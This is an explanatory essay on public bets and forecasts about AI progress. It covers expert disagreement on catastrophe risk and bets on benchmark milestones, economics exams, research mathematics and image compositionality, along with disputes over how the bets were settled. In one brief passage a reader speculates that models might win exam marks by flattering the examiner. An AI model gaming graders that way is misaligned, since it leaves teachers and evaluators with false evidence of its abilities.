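In the typical pair, a sceptic under the alias Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant, Yael, put it at 22.9%. If METR found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5%, and if it did not, she would go down to 19.4%. Blake would stay within a few hundredths of a point of 0.2% either way. So a yes would widen their gap from 22.7 points to 30.3, and a no would narrow it to 19.2. Blake thought a yes 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22.2%. The expected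 gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. (The researchers measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, on which it shrinks by 5.35%, so their own figure for the expected gap is 21.5.)

Sceptics could not expect any question to change their estimates much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of learning something that would raise that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance of that finding. So most of the expected agreement had to come from concerned participants becoming less worried when nothing happened.

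### Good bets that were poor cruxes

The sceptics and the concerned participants often disagreed about events before 2030. The table shows each group's median probability for some of these events, and how learning whether each one happened is expected to affect the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

| Event (by 2030 unless stated) | Sceptics | Concerned | Expected effect on disagreement |
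|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 1% | 25% | 5.4% smaller |
| The US government requires testing of AI before release | 10% | 80% | almost none |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 25% | almost none |
| An AI coding milestone | 70% | 65% | 1% larger |
| World output grows by over 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% | 5.3% larger |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 10.3% larger |

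The question about compulsory testing would have made an excellent bet. At odds implying a 45% probability, each side would have expected to gain 35% of the pot, compared with 12% for a bet on METR's findings at odds implying 13%. But the two groups were disagreeing about politics, as Ana and Ben were over the restaurant licence, and the median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate of the risk at all, whatever the government did.

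Concerned participants expected to learn most by 2030 from whether five alignment researchers they respected, including Christiano, would become less worried. If at least three of the five halved their risk estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%. The median sceptic's estimate would not change, because sceptics did not trust those researchers' reasoning. The sceptics' own best question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more by 2030. The alignment researchers would probably not change their minds that much, so the most likely result was that concerned participants would become slightly more worried and the gap between the two groups would grow.

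The two groups' forecasts for explosive growth did not overlap, with the lowest concerned forecast at 15% and the highest sceptical one at 11.2%. But the participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 would have become more worried about a catastrophe, eight would have become less worried, and four would not have changed their minds. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close. A bet like MacAskill and Moll's can therefore settle whether AI causes explosive growth without settling whether that growth is a bad sign.

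The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, so the gap narrowed only slightly. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they had learned from the news rather than from the sceptics. Misunderstanding probably does not explain why the groups stayed so far apart, because in a survey at the end each could summarise the other's main arguments well. A few participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them.

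### Do the views agree until late, or are they unfinished?

These searches may have failed because people with rival views make the same predictions until late in the development of AI. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that growth would look ordinary until the very end, and part of what Rosenberg and colleagues found. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. They differed much more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

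The survey of 2025 forecasts also offers some support. Epoch AI reported that the median respondent expected AI to solve 40% of a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it solved 40.7%. On a test of machine-learning research where human experts score 1, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Respondents who expected human-level machines early were about as accurate as those who expected them late, but their forecasts differed, so this is a weaker kind of agreement.

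Even if two people forecast the same test scores, they could still disagree about when AI will match humans. Epoch AI gave the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who expects this to happen fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take decades. They disagree partly about how much the scores mean.

The other explanation is that people have not worked out what their views predict. Christiano's unexplained "small" and the doubling of his IMO forecast within a week are both signs of this. A more striking case comes from the adversarial collaboration, where participants considered what they would think if AI killed people in two separate incidents by 2030, with more deaths in the second. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that this would raise the risk of a catastrophe to 37%. After the group spent about an hour on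 the question, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate for a world without the incidents. One person's answer was 90% and another's was 6%. Concerned participants also said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several then lowered them because of what policymakers were doing.

Each explanation fits some of the failures. Yudkowsky had a definite prediction about growth but no way to collect on it, so more thought would not have helped. It might have helped with machine translation, where Christiano could not say how surprised he would be without looking things up. Neither explanation covers the disagreement over compulsory testing, in which the two groups gave confident and very different forecasts for 2030 but agreed that the answer did not matter much.

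The sceptics and the concerned participants seem to have kept disagreeing mainly because they differed over what counts as evidence. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see AI do something dangerous. The concerned participants thought past experience was a poor guide to something unprecedented. A single early result can't settle that disagreement, because each group would judge the result by its own standard.

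### What bets do better and worse

Betting avoids a weakness in the Forecasting Research Institute's methods, because a bet has a named loser and usually a settlement date. A participant who says that her estimate would fall to 6% if alignment researchers changed their minds loses nothing if it doesn't, and nobody can check the 6% before 2100. The participants also appeared under aliases, so a bad forecast could not hurt their reputations.

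Bettors also have to agree on the wording. One of the institute's ten-minute questions was whether researchers would show AI models seeking things like resources or self-preservation as a means to other goals. A participant complained that his probabilities depended so much on who was judging that his forecast was "essentially meaningless", though he still gave one. Two people betting on the question would have had to agree on a judge first or drop it.

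People have no reason to bet against each other on a question when they give the same odds, even if the answer would affect their views very differently. The concerned group and the sceptics both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to AI alignment that most people who had studied it carefully thought should work. If that happened, the median concerned participant would have lowered their estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would not have changed theirs. These answers show that the concerned group saw alignment as the main obstacle to survival and the sceptics did not.

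Surveys don't need a disagreement about odds either, and they can compare hundreds of people. But the respondents may not be typical. The 2025 survey recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and three-quarters of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level machines.

Bettors can adopt the most useful part of the institute's method by writing down in advance how each result would change their view of the larger dispute, as Christiano did before the IMO. If a sceptic and a concerned participant had done this before betting on compulsory testing, they would probably have realised that neither result would change their views on the risk.

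## What did sceptics learn from losing bets to faster progress?

Several people who bet against rapid progress in AI later admitted that they had lost or probably would. Barnett and Besiroglu conceded their 2022 bet in 2023, and Barnett concluded that most of their tests had been easier than he thought. Caplan gave up his main argument against AI after a new model got an A on his economics exam, though he did not concede his bet. In August 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt conceded a bet on AI-written research papers more than three years early because AI had improved faster than he expected.

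Two of them also changed sides. Barnett bet on AI against Caplan two months before he conceded his own bet, and Besiroglu bet on AI against Litt in 2025.

### Seven milestones

In April 2022 an author on LessWrong urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, to sound an alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu thought the author had strongly overstated the chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years by putting it above 30%, and feared that the post would push people into something hasty. They offered to bet that no more than one of these seven things would happen by the deadline:

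- An AI scores above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.
- A company trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices.
- An AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- An AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, with one answer to each.
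- An AI wins an IMO gold under Christiano's criteria.
- A robot washes dishes, takes them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet, breaking none and taking less than 120% of the time a person needs.
- Tesla's self-driving cars make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

The two people who accepted each took a different version. The even-odds bet for 2026 made sense for someone who thought two milestones were more than 50% likely, and the 3-to-1 bet for 2030 made sense for someone who thought they were more than 75% likely.

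Readers disagreed widely about the list. One who worked with robots went through it item by item and expected none of the seven by 2026, though he did not want to bet money. Another expected all seven by 2024. Both were wrong about the IMO gold, which AI achieved in July 2025.

### Did the offer contradict the alarm?

Several critics objected that a person could believe the 30% claim and still sensibly refuse the bet. They were right about the 2030 version. Suppose Ana gives dangerous AI a 30% chance by 2030 and is sure that two of the milestones must come first. She must then think two milestones at least 30% likely, but the bet is attractive only above 75%. To reach 75%, she would also have to think two milestones about 64% likely if AI does not become dangerous by 2030 (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.64 ≈ 0.75), which does not follow from her 30% estimate.

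To challenge the 30% directly, Barnett and Besiroglu would have had to accept much worse odds, such as risking $700 to win $300 if two milestones did not happen by 2030. This bet would not have made sense for Barnett, because he already thought it more likely than not that two would happen.

Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of human-level AI, so anyone who thought dangerous AI might be close should be much more than 30% confident that they would be met. He also thought the even-odds version, which ended in 2026, directly challenged a claim by the alarm's author that the big changes would be obvious within three years, even if AI had not run out of control by then. This is a fair defence of the shorter bet, although it concerns a different sentence from the one he and Besiroglu had quoted.

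The two sides also disagreed about whether the milestones had to come before dangerous AI. Barnett said he would be baffled if dangerous AI were imminent while cars could not drive themselves, robots could not wash dishes and programs could not solve mathematics word problems. The alarm's author answered that an AI could become dangerous before robots could wash dishes, by being extraordinarily good at writing software while understanding the physical world not much better than existing systems did.

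Other critics complained that Barnett and Besiroglu seemed to expect rapid progress themselves, since they would bet only at even odds against such impressive feats by 2026. Barnett answered that there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy. He had chosen benchmarks because he thought people with opposite views about takeoff would both expect AI to master them before it transformed the economy. That made the bet easy for either camp to accept, but the result could provide little evidence about which camp was right.

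### Barnett's second look

A few months later, Google's Minerva model scored just over 50% on MATH. Until then, Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of the problems and on examples in blog posts. He now downloaded the problems, read through them, and found that many were routine calculations. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model, so it mainly reflected that nobody had tried a larger one.

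Barnett lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, which meant both bets had an expected value of zero for him. He moved his median date for human-level AI only a few years earlier, because he thought he had learned that the MATH benchmark was easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics.

He later went through all seven milestones and was shocked by his reasoning on almost every one:

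- **MMLU.** Random guessing scores 25%, and he had assumed 20%. Scores were on course to pass 90% within a few years.
- **The training run.** The computing power behind the largest models was doubling every six months, and three and a half more years of that would be enough for him to lose easily. (Seven doublings multiply it by 128.)
- **MATH.** He estimated that about 80% of the problems needed no real mathematical intuition.
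- **APPS.** A DeepMind paper had found that programs could pass all of a problem's tests without being correct, which he had missed.
- **The IMO gold.** Christiano might have exaggerated how hard it was.
- **The robot.** He still thought that he and Besiroglu had been right.
- **Tesla.** He had wanted a standard close to human driving but had not worked out what that meant in numbers. Most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives.

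A reader thought the sceptic was now being too hard on himself about MMLU. Untrained people score about 35% on it and experts about 90%, so 80% in every subject would still be impressive. The sceptic had also mistakenly used 2022 dollars in the bet's rule for adjusting the cost of a training run. By then he had concluded that making a good bet about AI timelines is "really, really hard".

### Conceding before the deadline

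GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, averaged above 86% on MMLU. Some readers thought this met the bet's MMLU milestone, but Barnett replied that the milestone required 80% in every subject, and he was not sure OpenAI had published results for each one. Another reader pointed to a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer. Barnett answered that the $1 billion in the bet had to be spent on training one model, not on buying a machine.

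He was right on both points, but on 16 March 2023 he conceded both bets and offered to pay at once. He thought he would very probably lose, and that any win would rest on a technicality. He also did not want to spend three more years making the same points while people declared victory early. Besiroglu did not join him in conceding then, but did so on 23 December.

The bettors would have lost the 2026 bet anyway. The IMO golds met one milestone five months before the deadline, and leading models had by then passed 90% on MATH. The bettors could still have disputed the MATH result, because the terms excluded any model that had seen test problems in training. One reader posted a study suggesting that this had happened, but others questioned whether it had compared problems of equal difficulty. When another reader later reviewed the list, all the benchmark and mathematics milestones had been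 met, but the robot and Tesla ones had not.

The robot and Tesla milestones could stay open long after machines can do the work. The dishwashing milestone requires a public video or report that gives the robot's failure rate and its time for at least ten dishes. The driving milestone requires Tesla to publish an error rate that includes mistakes a human driver prevented, and other companies' cars would not count, however good. In 2022, a reader asked why the terms left out firms such as Waymo.

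There was a separate argument about how much the loss should have changed Barnett's views. One critic reasoned that the bet was meant to disprove the 30% claim and had failed, so Barnett should now believe the claim and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. But failing to disprove a claim does not prove it. Suppose two milestones were certain to arrive by 2030 if dangerous AI was close, and 50% likely to if it was not. Their arrival would have a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise belief in the claim from 10% to 18%.

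Over two years, Barnett moved his median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms the human condition from about 2070 to 2047. He said he still expected regulation, war or other setbacks to keep impressive software from changing the world quickly. But he also thought there was a good chance of no major delay, and his single most likely date for the transformation was around 2034. Since he had already brought his median for the transformation forward by 23 years, his critics' real complaint was about the long gap he still expected between AI passing exams and AI changing the world, which none of the seven milestones measured.

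### Caplan's midterm

In January 2023 Caplan gave ChatGPT the midterm from his labour economics course. Tabarrok had told him that AI could already beat most of their students, but ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared Caplan to someone unimpressed by a chess-playing horse because it wins only three games in ten. Caplan conceded that a D was impressive "in some sense" but could not get excited.

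Barnett recalled in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that this reaction surprised him. Ten years earlier, AI usually could not give a coherent answer to an exam question, so he thought a D showed amazing progress. He challenged Caplan to a bet. By then, Caplan had won all 24 of his settled bets.

Caplan's *AI Bet!* (2023) gives the terms of his bet with Barnett. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI will get one attempt at each, and Caplan will grade its answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six. Otherwise Caplan wins $500, which Barnett paid him in advance.

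Since Caplan both sets and grades the exams, Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok or another economist they agree on. The economist can throw out a flawed or unfairly graded exam and replace it with the next most recent one. If he throws out more than four, the bet is off and Barnett gets his money back. Choosing Tabarrok was unusually generous of Caplan, who had set out to test Tabarrok's claim about AI.

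Caplan based his scepticism on a base rate, his estimate that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. He thought enthusiasm for AI looked more like mass hysteria than a sensible reaction. A reader replied that anyone who follows this rule will be right 95% of the time but will miss every transformative technology until it is too obvious to ignore. The rule also left out what Caplan knew about AI in particular, such as how recently it could not have earned a D.

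GPT-4 took the same exam two months after the bet began and scored 73, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me." He first suspected the model had trained on his blog post about the exam, which included the answers, but knowledgeable friends told him it had not. Barnett had also given GPT-4 the exam and marked its answers at 66, six points above the minimum for an A. GPT-4 got one true-or-false question wrong for Caplan and right for Barnett, so an AI near the borderline could gain or lose a grade by chance.

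To rule out memorised answers, Caplan then tried the first midterm from a new course, which had no earlier exams. According to his *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023), GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. Caplan called GPT-4 "the real deal" and compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who would not believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds. Some readers thought the marking was arbitrary. GPT-4 had lost five points on a question about a universal basic income, partly for not saying that the policy was obviously misguided. One reader wondered whether future models would do well on tests by learning to flatter the examiner.

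### Why Caplan did not concede

Caplan had expected AI to get about a C in 2023, a B within three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of the six exams were a coin toss between an A and a B, the AI would get at least five As only 7 times in 64, so Caplan would have had an 89% chance of winning. The true figure would be lower, because the same AI takes all six exams and its results would tend to rise and fall together. After GPT-4's first A, he put his chance of winning at 10% to 15%. On these numbers, one exam changed his odds by a factor of more than 40, whereas the IMO gold changed the odds by a factor of 2 for an observer of Christiano and Yudkowsky.

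Caplan kept the bet open because he might still win by luck, and added that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. His estimate of a 10% to 15% chance of winning is about right if the AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam, since it would then miss the target 11% of the time. But the estimate leaves almost no room for AI to improve, and Barnett had nearly six years to pick a better model. Early in 2025, traders on Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance, according to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

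Barnett and Caplan both expected to lose, but in the same month Barnett paid and Caplan, whose formal deadline is still January 2029, waited. Both choices fit the terms of their bets. Caplan had publicly said he had changed his mind, which matters more to an onlooker than when he pays.

### An exam that GPT-4 failed

The economist Steven Landsburg, of the University of Rochester, tried the same kind of test with questions from his second-year final exams. He reported in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023) that ChatGPT scored zero out of 90 and GPT-4 scored four.

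In one question, 100 identical people queue each day for raspberries at a controlled price. The government gives each of them a cup of coffee that costs $1 to provide and that they value at 75 cents. GPT-4 subtracted the value from the cost and answered that society loses $25. But free coffee attracts more people, and the queue grows until the extra waiting cancels out the benefit of the coffee. Nobody ends up better off, so society loses the full $100.

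GPT-4's two results look contradictory, and there is an odd link between them. One question on Caplan's exam asked what Landsburg had written about immigration, and GPT-4 got full marks for it. It did equally well on a question about Paul Krugman. But memory for what economists have written doesn't explain the A, because GPT-4 also earned 53 of the 80 marks on Caplan's other questions, or 66%. Landsburg's questions had more traps in them, and he was a stricter marker. He gave nothing for a correct profit calculation, for example, because students should know how to do it before they start the course. (He also had to correct an arithmetic mistake in his own model answers.)

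GPT-4's A in 2023 on the exam Caplan used for his bet with Barnett was real evidence of progress, since ChatGPT had got a D on the same exam. But GPT-4 did poorly on Landsburg's exam, so an economist could have reached nearly any conclusion about the level of AI by choosing the exam. Landsburg concluded that his students could stop worrying about AI overtaking them "anytime soon". Unlike Caplan, he gave no date, so nobody can say whether he was wrong.

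### Litt's bet on research mathematics

By March 2025 Besiroglu was betting on rapid AI progress. He later co-founded Mechanize, which builds environments for training AI. Daniel Litt, a number theorist and geometer at the University of Toronto, had been mocking exaggerated claims about AI on social media. Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750, so he needed a 25% chance of winning to break even.

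Besiroglu would win if, by March 2030, AI could write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals (Besiroglu 2025, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*). The AI must do original research without detailed guidance and may use $100,000 of computing per paper, Litt's rough estimate of what it costs for a top mathematician to write one. One lucky paper would not normally be enough.

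Litt was to judge the result himself, and promised to lean towards Besiroglu if it was unclear. The bet was a proxy for whether AI would do mathematical research better than the best mathematicians, and Litt did not know how he would decide if AI wrote great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others.

In February 2026 Daniel Litt wrote that he expected to lose his bet with Besiroglu. In the statement, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he also admitted that he had misjudged even the models that already existed. This had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content, which was mostly cautious. The bet had made him express that mood as a probability. At 3 to 1 he had implied that Besiroglu's chance of winning was below 25%, and eleven months later he thought it was above 50%.

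On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The main result on each problem had not improved for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reported that each solution cost less than $2,000, but that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Even so, the bet's budget would cover 50 attempts at that price, so a success rate of one in fifty might be enough if the solutions were good enough for the *Annals*.

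Litt conceded within days. No AI had yet met the terms, but he told Be Giant in *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* that he expected one to do so very soon. He had imagined that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but found that the models did excellent work in only a small part of mathematics. He thought they still lacked many human skills but made up for this with superhuman strengths, such as knowing almost everything in the field.

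### Easy tests, missed trends and faster progress

The losers' explanations imply different expectations about future progress. If a benchmark was easier than it looked, as Barnett concluded about MATH, AI should still struggle with a harder one. In 2022, one of his opponents offered to test this by betting again at the same odds, using a benchmark that better represented what Barnett had thought MATH measured. Barnett said he knew of no other good dataset, then declined because he had been too careless the first time. Three years later, AI solved five of the six IMO problems, which are much harder than most of those in MATH. Barnett's explanation accounted well for how he had misread MATH, but it was a poor reason to expect that AI would soon get stuck.

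Missing a trend is a different kind of mistake, because Barnett could have spotted the trend before he offered the bet. He said on Manifold that his timelines had been too long, and that he had not realised he was likely to lose unless progress slowed a lot. If so, his loss is poor evidence that AI sped up after 2022, because anyone who had extended the existing trend would have expected him to lose.

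Caplan and Litt had stronger grounds for saying that progress itself had surprised them. Each had a rough schedule in mind, and AI beat it by years on a test he had chosen and knew how to mark. Their surprise could still mean that their expectations were too low to begin with. Litt said that AI had gained missing abilities more easily than he expected, and that some of them had turned out not to be necessary. Thinking those abilities were necessary was a mistake about what research requires, and it would have misled him at any speed of progress.

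These men may also have been more willing than most sceptics to learn from losing, since they made specific bets and then wrote publicly about their mistakes. By September 2026 Litt expected progress that he found hard to imagine. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), he wrote that AI had gone in three years from being unable to add two numbers reliably to settling major open questions by itself, and that he expected the trend to continue for another year.

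## Why do people dispute who won, and which rules prevent it?

Barnett and Litt conceded before anyone had to rule on their bets. When bettors argue about who won, it is often over a detail that nobody thought about when they agreed the terms, such as whether a small globe counts as a bell. That question came up in a $100 bet between Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and a reader called Vitor. Alexander announced in September 2022 that he had won, retracted the claim, and eventually won in June 2025.

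### Five pictures

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw spheres and cubes, but it often mixed up which was red and which was on top. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality, which means combining parts as a description specifies. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix the problem. Vitor thought DALL-E 2 failed because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", or about as hard as building human-level intelligence. He offered to bet and asked for ideas on how to make the claim testable.

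Alexander proposed the terms, which he reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image generator that either of them could use, with Alexander choosing which one:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a key in the mouth of the raven on her shoulder
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
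- in digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The generator would produce ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, one or more of the ten images was "correct in every particular". If the bettors disagreed, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern would judge.

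Under these terms, each image had to meet a strict standard, but the generator could pass with as few as three correct images out of 50. If each image had an independent 7% chance of being correct, a set of ten would include at least one correct image about half the time.

### A victory declared and withdrawn

DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts. Over the next three months, Alexander persuaded Google to run them on Parti and Imagen, two generators it had not released. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he gave Parti two out of five, though it had drawn a third scene correctly in its eleventh image. He gave Imagen three, for the cat, the llama and the basketball, and declared victory.

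Google did not let Imagen draw people, so Alexander had replaced every human with a robot. He accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer, reasoning that the change had made farmers harder to draw. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the change may also have made the cat prompt easier. Men in top hats are common in pictures, so a generator that draws whatever is usual will put the hat on the man, but it could put the hat on the cat if the man is replaced with a robot, because robots in top hats are rare. Other readers noticed that the grammar of the prompt allowed either figure to wear the hat.

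Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, asked ten raters to check the images. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat and none accepted the farmer. They split five to five over the best llama because some doubted that the globe near its rear was a bell or was attached to the animal. Surge scored Imagen at one out of five, and Alexander would still have been one image short of winning if the llama had counted.

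Surge also showed raters the images alone and asked them to guess the prompts. In the guesses it published for the cat picture, nobody mentioned a factory or thought the robot was looking at the cat. So the one image that nearly everyone accepted might have failed if the raters had not known what to look for. Alexander and Vitor had not specified which kind of check to use.

Alexander withdrew his claim and apologised "to Vitor and others", according to the copy of his retraction on the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Edwin Chen* page.

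### From two out of five to five

Edwin Chen, who runs Surge, repeated the test on newer generators in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (2024). He gave DALL-E 3 two out of five and Midjourney none. Nine of DALL-E 3's ten cat pictures passed, but only two of its ten farmer pictures did. If its true success rate on farmers was 20%, another set of ten would have no correct image about 11% of the time.

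DALL-E 3 came very close to the third success Alexander needed, as accepting either of two astronaut pictures would have been enough. In the first, the fox wore lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut. In the second, the astronaut held the fox, but when Surge AI asked people to describe the picture without seeing the prompt, one person saw a cherry at the fox's mouth and another saw its tongue.

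Prediction market traders had put a 62% chance on Chen granting the win for 2023, and some of them insulted him when he did not. Forecasters in Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) had put the chance at 90%. That question asked whether a generator would win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", so they had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the technology would get. The original terms named Gwern and gave Chen no role.

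Late in 2024, Alexander gave Google's Imagen 3 three out of five. He tried to reach Chen for confirmation, got no answer and decided to wait for the deadline. The LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five, probably for the same pictures. Both faulted the raven, but Alexander also thought the fox had no lipstick.

| Date | Generator | Graded by | Prompts correct |
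|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| Later in 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | LessWrong post | 4 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, then Gwern | 5 |

On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which got all five right at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Some readers still thought the ball was orange, that the factory looked like a boiler room, or that the lines in the stained glass did not join up as real leading would. These objections did not change the result, because Alexander needed only three of the five pictures to win. Similar quibbles had decided the result in 2022 and 2024, when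 the scores were close to the threshold.

### Did the bet test what Vitor had claimed?

Vitor conceded, but he was unhappy with Alexander's conduct. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, he described waking up in 2022 to hundreds of comments that treated the bet as over, although nobody had asked for his opinion. He also denied agreeing to the robots, whereas Alexander wrote in his 2025 post that they had both agreed. Alexander apologised in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, accepting that he had shifted the terms and made every announcement without consulting Vitor.

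Vitor thought the terms pointed in the right direction but the examples were too easy. He noted that he would have won a two-year bet, and the scores up to January 2024 support him. He also thought AI was still very far from truly solving the problem. For example, when he asked Claude to add a small feature to a script, it described its changes well but returned a script that was half the original length and did not run.

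In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He asked GPT-4o four times to draw five characters in a row, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed every time. Alexander had reported a similar failure when he combined a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a raven, a key and a newspaper in one picture, and the raven ended up nearly an arm's length from the fox's neck. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once.

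GPT-4o's result is strong evidence against Vitor's expectation that image generators would keep confusing who wears the lipstick. A generator that was right only half the time would get five first attempts correct just once in 32 tries. But a picture cannot show whether the system that drew it has an internal model of the world. Some readers believed that GPT-4o makes images by a different method from DALL-E 2. If so, its success does not show that a larger version of the old technology would have been enough, which was part of Alexander's argument.

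Neither Alexander nor Vitor had written down in 2022 what a win would imply about understanding. Three years later, Alexander could treat the result as support for his view that understanding is just matching deeper patterns, while Vitor could say the real problem remained.

### A source that never reported

Alexander and his critics argued about what was in a picture, but bettors can also dispute who won when everyone agrees on the facts. After the two IMO golds of July 2025, people who had bet on such a result at Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, still lost almost everything they had staked.

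The rules, as listed by Struct, first required payment if "any AI gets a gold medal" by the end of the year. They then named two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, and required payment if either showed that an AI had won "the challenge/prize". A trader could easily read these as two descriptions of one event, but because of the Grand Challenge's open-source condition, a company could reach a gold-medal score without winning the challenge.

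A backup source would have avoided this. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* relied on "reliable publications", which had a month after the contest to report a result. Polymarket used the same two prize bodies again for 2026, according to Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*. In June 2026 traders were paying 82 cents for YES, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. They may have expected one of the bodies to award its prize this time, or they may have read only the first sentence of the rules.

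### Was "Architects of AI" a win for AI?

In December 2025, *Time* magazine named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. People had bet $55 million on the choice at Polymarket and $19 million at its rival Kalshi, according to *The limits of prediction markets* by the political scientist Erin Lockwood (2026). The options included "AI" and several technology executives, but nobody had foreseen the magazine's phrase.

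Polymarket and Kalshi both decided that "AI" had lost, though bettors had put more than $6 million on it at Polymarket alone, 404 Media reported. According to Briefly's *Kalshi users are in an uproar*, Polymarket explained that the result depended on the person or thing *Time* had named, not what appeared on the cover. Kotaku quoted a losing bettor who objected that AI was "literally on the cover and in the title".

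The sites also disagreed on who had won. According to a summary by AllMind, Polymarket paid people who had chosen "Other", while Kalshi paid those who had chosen executives such as Sam Altman and Jensen Huang. Manifold's *Who will be TIME Magazine's 2025 Person of the Year?* split the result, giving about half to "Other" and about an eighth each to Altman, Huang, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. Manifold's option for AI received nothing, although it covered "any other variation" of AI.

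Each of these rulings is defensible. A literal reading supports the sites, because people who build AI are not AI. But someone who bought "AI" was probably predicting that *Time* would make AI the subject of its award, and it did. The bettors had expected the magazine to name either a person or a technology, so they had never had to choose between these readings.

Lockwood argued that prediction markets still depend on human judgement, despite claims that they discover information automatically. In the copy of her essay on interest.co.nz, she noted that Polymarket settles controversial cases by a vote among holders of a digital token, while Kalshi has no formal process for disputes. More money does not seem to produce clearer rules. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reported that people bet over $170 million on a ceasefire between the United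 States and Iran, and traders soon disputed the result.

### Tests that developers have seen and systems that outsiders cannot run

Alexander's five prompts had been on a popular blog for three years when GPT-4o drew them. Marcus objected that a company can produce training data for any problem it knows about, so success on a published prompt is weak evidence of how the system would do on prompts it has never seen. Researchers call this problem contamination, and one of Barnett's readers had raised the same concern about the MATH benchmark.

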